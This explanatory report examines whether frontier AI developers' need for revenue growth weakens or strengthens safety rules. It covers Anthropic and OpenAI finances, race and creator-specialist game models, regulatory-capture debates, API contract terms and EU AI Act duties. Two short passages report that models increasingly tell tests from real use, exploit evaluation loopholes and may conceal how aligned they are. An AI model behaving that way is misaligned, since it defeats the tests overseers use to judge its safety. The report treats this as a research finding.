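# How frontier AI developers' growth incentives shape safety governance and standards

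## Developers, deployers and the rules that bind them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse documents, among other tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Only fast growth in users, revenue and investment can sustain their spending. They also strongly influence the rules for their own technology by publishing safety policies, sending experts to standards committees and lobbying the legislatures that regulate them. Critics suspect that the need for growth weakens those rules, which would be a form of regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Defenders reply that customers avoid unsafe products, so a company that wants to grow quickly has good reason to be careful. The dispute matters to hospitals, banks and other organisations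 that rely on both the models and the rules.

### From the model to the hospital

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. A medical-records software firm buys access and uses the model to add a feature that drafts discharge summaries from patients' files. A hospital buys the software, and its doctors sign the summaries. The records firm is a downstream provider because it builds its own product on a frontier developer's model. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its own customers. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinctions, but it uses "provider" for anyone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market.

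The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, and the records firm knows what instructions it gives the model. The hospital knows its patients and is accountable to them if a summary leaves out an allergy, but it has no contract with the developer. If the developer switches to a newer model that is better at programming but slightly worse at drug names, the hospital may learn of the change from its own doctors.

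Real companies often hold several of these positions at once. Anthropic sells both access to its Claude models and finished applications, so it supplies firms like the records company and may also compete with them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), more than half of the customers that had brought it at least $100,000 over a year were using both kinds of product by September 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft likewise rent computing power to Anthropic and sell rival models.

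### Where the pressure to grow comes from

Training a frontier model and running it for customers takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and developers contract for much of it years before they know what they will sell. The clearest figures come from the prospectus (Form S-1) that Anthropic published in October 2026, before its shares began trading in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives the annual figures, and the amended filing added third-quarter results. Those results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the interim quarters.

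OpenAI has not published a prospectus. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives its 2025 figures, citing the Financial Times. The latest revenue figure comes from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. This figure is OpenAI's own annualised measure, which adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is not directly comparable with quarterly sales.

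| Company and period | Revenue | Loss or spending | Standing of the figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Operating loss of $8.1 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Unaudited | Financial Express |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | Spending of $34 billion | Press report | Stan |
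| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion, annualised | – | Company measure, from unnamed people | Hindustan Times |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment tied to financing agreements (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The total is therefore a poor guide to the company's financial position.

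Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion over a year, roughly the amount due. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. These contracts are risky because, as Anthropic told investors, customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of the infrastructure costs the same whether they use it or not. Slower growth than expected could therefore strain Anthropic's cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

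Anthropic could afford to delay a model without threatening its survival. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale then raised $81.3 billion more. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still has most of the money it ever raised. But it could not honour all its commitments, which are about 25 times its revenue over the past twelve months, without selling far more than it does now.

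Investors add to the pressure, though less directly than in most companies. Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. But shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital and lower the value of employees' shares. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which invested $26 billion alongside the public offering, are also suppliers, so they gain when Anthropic buys more compute.

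OpenAI is earlier in the same process. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, and *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) described it as under pressure to show that it could generate enough cash to justify its valuation. By November its annualised revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The Journal's sources for the 20% figure largely blamed the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2. Customers can evidently hold back spending quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many large clients had no long-term contract. A developer that spends an extra three months on safety tests gives its rivals that time to win over such clients.

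### Four layers of rules

The rules that bind developers come in four layers, which differ in who writes them and in who can change them.

Company safety policies are the most flexible of these rules, because a company that wrote its policy alone can change it without anyone else's agreement. In these policies, developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

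A public body usually backs a code of practice. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet those duties either way.

Technical standards turn general duties into procedures and measurements. Expert committees write them, and many of the experts work for the companies concerned. Standards can carry considerable legal weight. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, and once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The last layer is law, which regulators and courts enforce.

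A developer that writes a voluntary safety policy may also be drafting part of a later law. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn existing practices into legal requirements. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, for instance, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them decide much of its content.

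The substance of a rule lies in what it requires, of whom, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone breaks it. For example, a rule might require developers to give notice when they change a model. Under a weak version, the developer decides which changes are significant and posts a notice on its website when it likes. Nobody checks, and there is no penalty for forgetting. Under a strict version, the developer must give every downstream provider thirty days' notice of any change that raises the error rate on an agreed set of medical tasks, and the downstream provider must pass the notice to the hospital. An outside auditor samples the records, and a missed notice brings a fine. A survey that only counted notification rules would score the two versions alike, even though only the strict one would have given the hospital time to check the drug names.

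### Explaining a convenient rule

The fact that a rule suits a company does not prove that the company shaped it for that reason. If a developer drops a test from its safety policy a month before a large release, growth is the obvious explanation, because the test took time and the company wanted the revenue, but several others could fit the same facts.

A company may change its safety policy because it has learned something new. A test can become unnecessary because a danger turned out smaller than feared or a safeguard worked. New evidence can also lead developers to tighten their practices. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If evidence drives the policy changes, each should follow a dated result that outsiders can check, and over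 the years the policies should loosen in some places and tighten in others.

Alternatively, the test may have stopped working. The same report finds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue what their makers intend, "may decline as a result" of such concealment. If a technical limit is the real cause, government laboratories and academics with no product to sell should find the test useless too. The technical explanation is also more likely if the developer replaces the test with a check of similar cost than if it replaces it with nothing.

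Sincere belief is harder to establish, because anyone can profess it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promising after the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". A position that costs money is better evidence than a promise. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company has since told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The refusal looks like a poor way to increase revenue, though a reputation for principle may also attract customers.

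Belief and incentive can also favor the same decisions. Anthropic presents its share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A person who thinks careful developers must stay at the frontier will see growth as a safety measure, and no interview or internal memo could then separate the safety motive from the commercial one. Founders who believed they should stop building would also have struggled to raise money, so the beliefs found at the frontier are likely to be ones that investors can accept.

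Governments also have preferences of their own. In the dispute with the Pentagon, the government wanted looser limits than the supplier did. A state that wants investment, military capability or a lead over a rival may write a lenient rule that no company requested. Dates and drafts can help show whether companies influenced a rule. Influence is an unlikely explanation if officials held the position before the companies lobbied them. It is likely if the next draft contains wording that only one company had proposed, although an official may have welcomed good wording for something the government already wanted.

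If the growth explanation is right, changes should cluster around funding rounds, share sales and rivals' releases, and most of them should cut costs or delay. They should also be more common at companies that depend on outside capital than at Google and Meta, whose advertising income helps to pay for their models. These comparisons can make one explanation more likely than another but will rarely settle the matter, because the developers watch one another closely and face the same discoveries and many of the same governments at the same time. More than one explanation can also be true of a single change.

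### When growth rewards safety

Growth could also push developers toward stricter rules. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, so safety leads to commercial success. Anthropic's customer growth is at least consistent with this. By September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in $100,000 or more over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Banks and hospitals tend to ask about errors and data leaks before they sign contracts.

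Developers also have reason to be careful because accidents can damage their reputations, but each developer's reputation depends partly on what its rivals do. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A careful developer therefore suffers some of the harm from a careless rival's accident and gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it has a reason to want strict rules for everyone. It may also have a less admirable reason, since smaller competitors would find such rules harder to meet.

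Liability works in a similar way, up to a point. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged people could sue it over harm its models cause. Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. A company can lose no more than it has, and a disaster larger than that costs it nothing extra, so the prospect of damages does little to discourage the worst outcomes.

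Business customers also overlook some risks. The hospital will notice a wrong discharge summary, but it cannot tell, and has little commercial reason to ask, whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. The pursuit of growth may therefore give developers a reason to make models reliable in daily use, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters that harm people outside the contract. Even the pressure for reliability depends on customers' bargaining power. Either of the two customers that together provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue could probably have insisted on notice of model changes, while a single hospital that uses the model through a records firm would depend on that firm to have asked for notice.

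## What formal models predict

Growth can reward or punish careful developers, depending on what a company loses by coming second, who pays for safety work and who can see the results. Economists and philosophers have built simple models that separate these factors. The models show how self-interested companies would behave under stated assumptions, but they contain no data on real AI companies, so they cannot show that the need for growth has changed any rule.

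### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

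A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could simply measure lost business. A developer that has promised to buy years of computing power has more to lose by coming second than one that has not.

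Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses safety s, and the follower decides whether to overtake. To do so, the follower must make up the whole lead by skimping on precautions, which leaves it with safety just under s − lead. That is also what overtaking is worth to it, because it is the chance that its project succeeds. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then receives 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

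s − lead ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible because its payoff is s, but the follower will overtake it if its safety level exceeds lead / e. The highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken is therefore min(1, lead / e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep safety at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised safety to 0.6, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader can keep safety at only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader wins in both cases, but the threat that the follower might cut precautions is enough to hold the leader's safety down, even if the follower never does so.

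In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors raises the chance of disaster when everyone knows who is ahead, because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%, because no leader can see that a rival is close behind. The percentages depend on invented units and are not forecasts, but in the model, openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The danger also falls when skill matters much more than risk-taking, because skimping on safety then adds little speed.

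The model does not include regulation, but its arithmetic can be applied to it. If a regulator required every team to keep its safety at 0.8 or above, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 could choose complete safety, because the follower could not legally cut its own safety enough to overtake it. A leading developer might sincerely want such a rule while also benefiting from it.

### A creator and a specialist

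The race model has no customers, and nobody builds on anyone else's work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain instead. A creator develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, much as the records firm does for the hospital. The players move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.
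2. The creator and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The creator brings the model to some level of safety and performance, or walks away.
4. The specialist improves it further, or walks away.
5. The finished product earns revenue, and the two share it. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version the only quality is safety. Revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the creator takes a share d of the revenue, the payoffs are

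creator: d × final safety − (creator's safety)²

specialist: (1 − d) × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)².

Without a rule, the creator and the specialist split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. The creator has a reason to contribute because the specialist will add 0.25 whatever it receives, so any safety the creator leaves out lowers both the final product's safety and its revenue.

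If a rule holds only the specialist to a minimum safety level of 0.49, slightly below the level the product reaches without the rule, the specialist must fill any gap up to that minimum. The creator can then stop work without losing much revenue. If the revenue split stays equal, the creator does nothing and the specialist does everything for almost no profit. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies foresee this and choose the split that gives them the largest combined payoff, the creator does half the work but takes 87.75% of the revenue. Safety falls to 0.49 in both cases.

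| Minimum safety | Creator's share | Creator's safety | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist, equal split | 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 for the specialist, new split | 87.75% | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 1 for the specialist, equal split | 50% | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

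Laufer and colleagues work through the cases with no rule, with the new split and with a minimum for both companies. The other two rows come from applying their formulas to an equal split.

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but other minimums can cause a larger one. If the split stays equal, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will lower safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs rise with the square of the work. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety, because the product must meet it.

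The last row of the table shows why a strong rule can help everyone. Both companies would earn more if each added 0.5, but they cannot rely on an agreement to do so. Once the creator has added 0.5, the specialist can raise its own earnings from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, which leaves the creator with 0.125. The creator expects this, so it never adds 0.5. Minimums for both companies act as a commitment device because they make the agreement enforceable.

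The table also suggests that creators will lobby for strict rules that apply only to specialists. Such a rule produces as much safety as a strict rule for both, but the creator earns 0.414 instead of 0.25 and the specialist earns nothing. A self-interested creator would therefore tell lawmakers to regulate how people use AI and leave the underlying models alone. Someone with no stake might give the same advice for other reasons, such as that a medical regulator understands hospitals better than neural networks.

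When Laufer and colleagues add performance as a second quality, a safety minimum can still backfire under three different ways of bargaining over revenue. They also vary whether working on both qualities at once costs extra. In these simulations, when the minimum covers only the specialist, the creator puts its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist. That arrangement would suit a developer under pressure to grow.

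### Capture in two directions

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of commitment may explain why some companies openly call for regulation. The economist George Stigler gave a less flattering explanation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Readers have identified the article with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it.

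Stigler's mechanism depends on small groups organising more easily than large ones, an idea he borrowed from Mancur Olson, according to a 2021 essay in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago. A few producers each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists and make campaign donations. Millions of consumers each lose a little, and most never hear about the rule, so politicians respond to the producers.

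Capture can weaken a rule. An established developer may persuade officials to let it decide which model changes are significant enough to report, or to remove the outside auditor from the rule. Capture can also strengthen a rule, because companies can use regulation to keep competitors out, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their assessment of Stigler. A licence that costs $10 million a year would hardly matter to a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, but it could put a start-up out of business.

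A rule can have this effect even if no incumbent asked for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. US drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Both may still do more good than harm. Safety campaigners and large companies can also support the same rule for different reasons. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because illegal alcohol sellers and churches both had reason to support bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

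Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses in Stigler's article. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies regulation, warns that a rule is not proof of capture just because a firm wanted it. He says anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the change and worked for it. The leader in the race model wanted the minimum of 0.8, but that minimum would not count as capture under this test because it also made the public safer.

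The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts that technology companies will seek regulatory barriers at all. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He argues that big technology firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage, citing a legal study of how Amazon grew within antitrust law. He worries more about lobbying by doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI. A central regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's work.

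Ball's argument addresses only half of the capture theory. A company that never asks for barriers may still ask for weaker rules, and Ball accepts that regulated firms often shape rules to suit their business, sometimes without any corruption. Regulators of a highly technical industry find it hard not to defer to the people who understand it. His evidence also comes from a period when the large technology firms faced few rules written specifically for them, so it may be a poor guide to how they will behave when legislators are drafting such rules.

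Other scholars expect incumbents to benefit from AI regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) does not address Ball directly but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who will capture the rules. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms, because those firms gain a lot from a badly designed rule while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Peltzman's examples suggest another objection to Ball, since a barrier that arises by accident protects incumbents just as well as one they lobbied for.

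A rule's design offers some evidence about which view is right. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals should oppose exemptions for them, while one that wants less work should welcome exemptions and ask for one itself. Rules that apply only to the largest developers are therefore hard to explain as barriers, at least at first. Ball notes that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold based on today's best models will eventually catch smaller firms that may struggle to comply. An incumbent's position on raising the threshold over time would then reveal more about its motives than its position on the law itself.

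### When safety pays

Developers might not need strict rules if safe products sold better. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the conditions under which profit alone would make a company careful. The company must know how safe its product is, and customers must be able to find out, either before they buy or by watching what goes wrong. Customers must also refuse to pay full price for a riskier product. The company must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, so that a damaged reputation costs more than a quick sale brings in.

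Courts and regulators can help when these conditions fail. If buyers cannot judge a product's safety, the threat of a lawsuit still gives the seller a reason to care about it. Courts and regulators are also needed to address harm to people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. But lawsuits deter a company only up to what it can afford to pay, and regulators need good information to set sensible rules.

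AI weakens all three sources of discipline. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for dangerous behaviour, and its developer may not understand it well enough to do so either. Much of the harm falls on people other than the developer and the customer. If a court buys biased software to predict reoffending, for example, the software's mistakes will hurt defendants more than the court. Regulators face the same technical uncertainty as developers, and companies can often move to a country with lighter rules. Waiting for failures to reveal the risks is also a very poor approach when a failure could be catastrophic.

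Competition makes the problem worse if being first brings a large reward. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company cuts safety work to go faster and its rivals follow, until all of them are in roughly the same positions as before but with riskier products. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not race in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept.

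A penalty can make thorough testing the better choice for competing developers. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both test their models thoroughly and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it earns 0 and its rival earns 4. A developer that is 90% sure its rival will test thoroughly can expect 2.7 from doing the same and 3.7 from skimping on testing, so it skimps. It would skimp even if it were certain, because 4 is more than 3. A penalty of 2 for skimping reduces the 3.7 to 1.7, and thorough testing then earns more whatever the rival does.

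Trust matters more when a company wants to test if its rival does, but fears being the only one to do so. Openness about testing can then help by reassuring each company that the other is testing too. This is consistent with the race model, in which the harmful information is about capability. Publishing that information can alarm the leading company by showing that its lead is narrow.

Companies can also try to police one another, but they seem to need an outside enforcer. Askell and colleagues compare US self-regulation schemes in the nuclear power and chemical industries. Observers generally judge the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

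Microsoft's position on facial recognition shows how hard it can be to infer a company's motives. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in measures against misuse, since the market might not repay a company that did so alone. A company that wanted to be careful without losing business to less careful rivals would take this position, but so might one that hoped to burden smaller vendors with compliance costs.

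### How well the assumptions fit in 2026

The 2013 model's assumption of a single winner fits the industry poorly, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shut the other out of the market. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach a finish line, and this looks closer to the industry of 2026. The pressure remains in such a race because even a temporary lead is valuable, as OpenAI's stalled revenue suggests. But a company can survive in second place, and companies that interact repeatedly can reward or punish one another's conduct. The 2013 model would become more realistic if a sudden leap gave one developer a lasting advantage.

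Competitors also differ in their enmity toward one another. Alphabet and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and supply it, so they recover some of what they lose when it wins a customer, whereas OpenAI does not. The model would therefore predict that, with the same lead, Anthropic can be more cautious when its closest competitor is Google rather than OpenAI.

Developers know a good deal about their rivals' released models, which anyone can test, but much less about unreleased ones. The expression c − s also oversimplifies the trade-off between safety and speed, because the single number s combines everyday reliability, which helps sell a model, with precautions against rare disasters, which mostly delay its release.

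The creator and specialist game matches the real order of work, because developers train models before other firms adapt them. But in practice the creator moves again whenever it replaces a model, and the specialist must then recheck its product. The game also leaves out competition between developers and the firms they supply. A small records firm may have to accept the developer's standard terms without bargaining over revenue.

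A more serious problem is that the game assumes the specialist can always make up for what the creator leaves undone. The records firm can check drug names against a database, but it cannot retrain the model to stop it explaining how to grow a pathogen. The game also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish every failure. Real tests are less dependable, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A company could therefore meet a legal minimum in tests and still sell an unsafe product.

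Frontier developers fit Stigler's picture of a few organised producers well, but not all of their opponents are scattered consumers. Ball points out that hospitals, banks and law firms have powerful lobbies. These lobbies may care more about protecting their members' work than about the reliability of the models those members buy, so their influence will not necessarily produce the rules that deployers need. Governments also do not simply supply whatever rules companies request, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

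Markets reward safety most reliably when sellers can wait years for the returns. Developers have repeat customers and reputations to protect, but they also have large bills due soon. Anthropic has enough cash to wait, but a developer with similar bills and less money might not be able to delay a model for reputational benefits that would come only years later.

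## What deployers need and what developers give them

The hospital cannot retrain the model that drafts its discharge summaries, but it is accountable for mistakes in them. In the creator-and-specialist game, a weak rule let the creator leave the safety work to the specialist. Contracts, company documents and published research show how frontier developers divide that work with their customers in practice.

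### What a hospital or a bank needs

The hospital needs to know how well the model does its particular job. A high score on a medical exam does not show how often a model omits an allergy when summarizing a 60-page file. Tests of a developer's own chatbot may not help much either. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of the chatbot's safeguards may be missing when another firm connects to the model directly. The records firm therefore has to test its finished product, and the developer's results would help it decide where to look for faults.

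Test results describe one version of a model, so the hospital also needs a warning before the supplier changes or withdraws that version. For some products, untracked changes could also be a legal problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by operating other software. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Such drift is harder to trace if a supplier replaces the underlying model without notice.

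If one hospital finds that the model confuses two drug names, other hospitals that use it need an incident report, and only the developer can send one to every firm that builds on the model. Deployers also need the developer to give outside auditors access to its private records. They need a fair split of liability, so that each company pays for the errors it could have prevented.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, already requires several of these things. When an outside technology service supports an important function, the bank's contract must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service and to help when an incident occurs. The contract must also let the bank, its auditors and its supervisor inspect the supplier. The act does not specify how accurate a model must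 be or who pays for its errors.

### What the contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of late November 2026, the customer carries most of the risk of a wrong answer. Anthropic provides its models "as is" and does not promise that their output is accurate or fit for any particular purpose. The customer must judge whether the output suits its use and whether a person should review it, and must tell its own users to check factual claims independently.

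The customer can recover no more from Anthropic than the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, and nothing for lost profits or other indirect losses. Suppose the records firm paid Anthropic $200,000 over the year and owes $3 million in compensation because a summary omitted an allergy. Even if an arbitrator found Anthropic negligent, the firm could recover at most $200,000 unless the applicable law overrode the cap.

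The injured patient never agreed to the cap and could try to sue Anthropic directly. But the records firm has promised to cover claims against Anthropic that relate to data the firm or its users supplied, which includes the patient's file. On a broad reading, the firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence too, and the cap does not apply to that promise. An arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly, and the clause also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from, among other things, Anthropic's own violations of law.

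Anthropic accepts uncapped risk in one area by agreeing to defend paying customers against claims that their use of the model, or its output, infringes someone's intellectual property. This indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining the model with other companies' technology, which every downstream provider does.

Customers must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how they use the service and promptly report a compromised account. The contract's main text does not require Anthropic to tell customers about errors that others have found in a model, warn them before it changes or retires a model, or let their auditors examine its records. Customers may test the output but may not reverse engineer the service. They usually get 30 days before new contract terms take effect, and 30 days' notice if Anthropic ends the contract without cause. Anthropic can suspend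 service sooner for several reasons, including that serving the customer would become materially more expensive. Supplementary documents and signed amendments can change all these terms, so a large bank may have negotiated much better ones.

Under OpenAI's services agreement of June 2025, if an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI would email the customer, who then had five business days to respond. OpenAI's version for US federal buyers contained the same clause. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether a reduction was material, and a new model that was better at programming but slightly worse at drug names might not count. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, features still in testing come without warranties or indemnities. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary that no person has checked, puts OpenAI's liability cap at twelve months' fees, the same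 as Anthropic's.

These terms are weak evidence that growth has distorted anything. Software companies have disclaimed warranties and capped damages for decades, regardless of how fast they were growing. A developer also cannot guarantee accuracy across thousands of uses it did not foresee. Growth gives developers a further reason to keep the convention, since uncapped liability would become riskier with every new customer. But neither convention nor technical difficulty explains why a standard contract should omit advance notice of a new version. A developer can give notice without predicting how the new version will behave. Giving notice would, however, somewhat limit its freedom to release models quickly and to take computing power away from old ones.

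Courts could move some of the risk back to developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US judges can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice in its industry. In a 1932 case, a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugboats commonly went without one. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety frameworks could help judges decide what is reasonable for AI. An injured person would still have to prove what the developer did, which is difficult when its testing is secret. A proposed EU directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

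### What EU law adds

The AI Act supplies part of what the contracts leave out. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare and update documentation for firms that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties, although the provider may protect its trade secrets.

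Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, and the formats of inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain how to integrate the model and, where applicable, describe the data used to train and test it. The Code of Practice turns this list into a standard form, which separates what downstream providers receive from what only regulators may request. Companies that sign the Code also agree to answer reasonable questions from downstream providers, normally within 14 days.

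A records firm can learn a good deal from this documentation, but Annex XII does not require results from tests on medical files or a fixed notice period before a model changes. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the Act imposes no general duty to tell their customers and gives customers no right to send in an auditor.

The documentation also reaches only the records firm, so the hospital must rely on that firm to pass on what matters. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act treats the model and the product built on it separately, with different duties for the model's provider, the product's provider and the deployer. If the product counts as high-risk, the records firm must give the hospital instructions for use, but most of the European standards that would spell out the high-risk requirements were still working drafts in early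 2026.

The model providers' duties took effect in August 2025, and regulators gained the power to impose penalties a year later. Meta, which has not signed the code, must show in another way that it complies.

### What developers publish

A deployer choosing between models also depends on what developers tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89% of them, and then resolved their disagreements. The index covers only public information, so it misses anything developers give customers in confidence.

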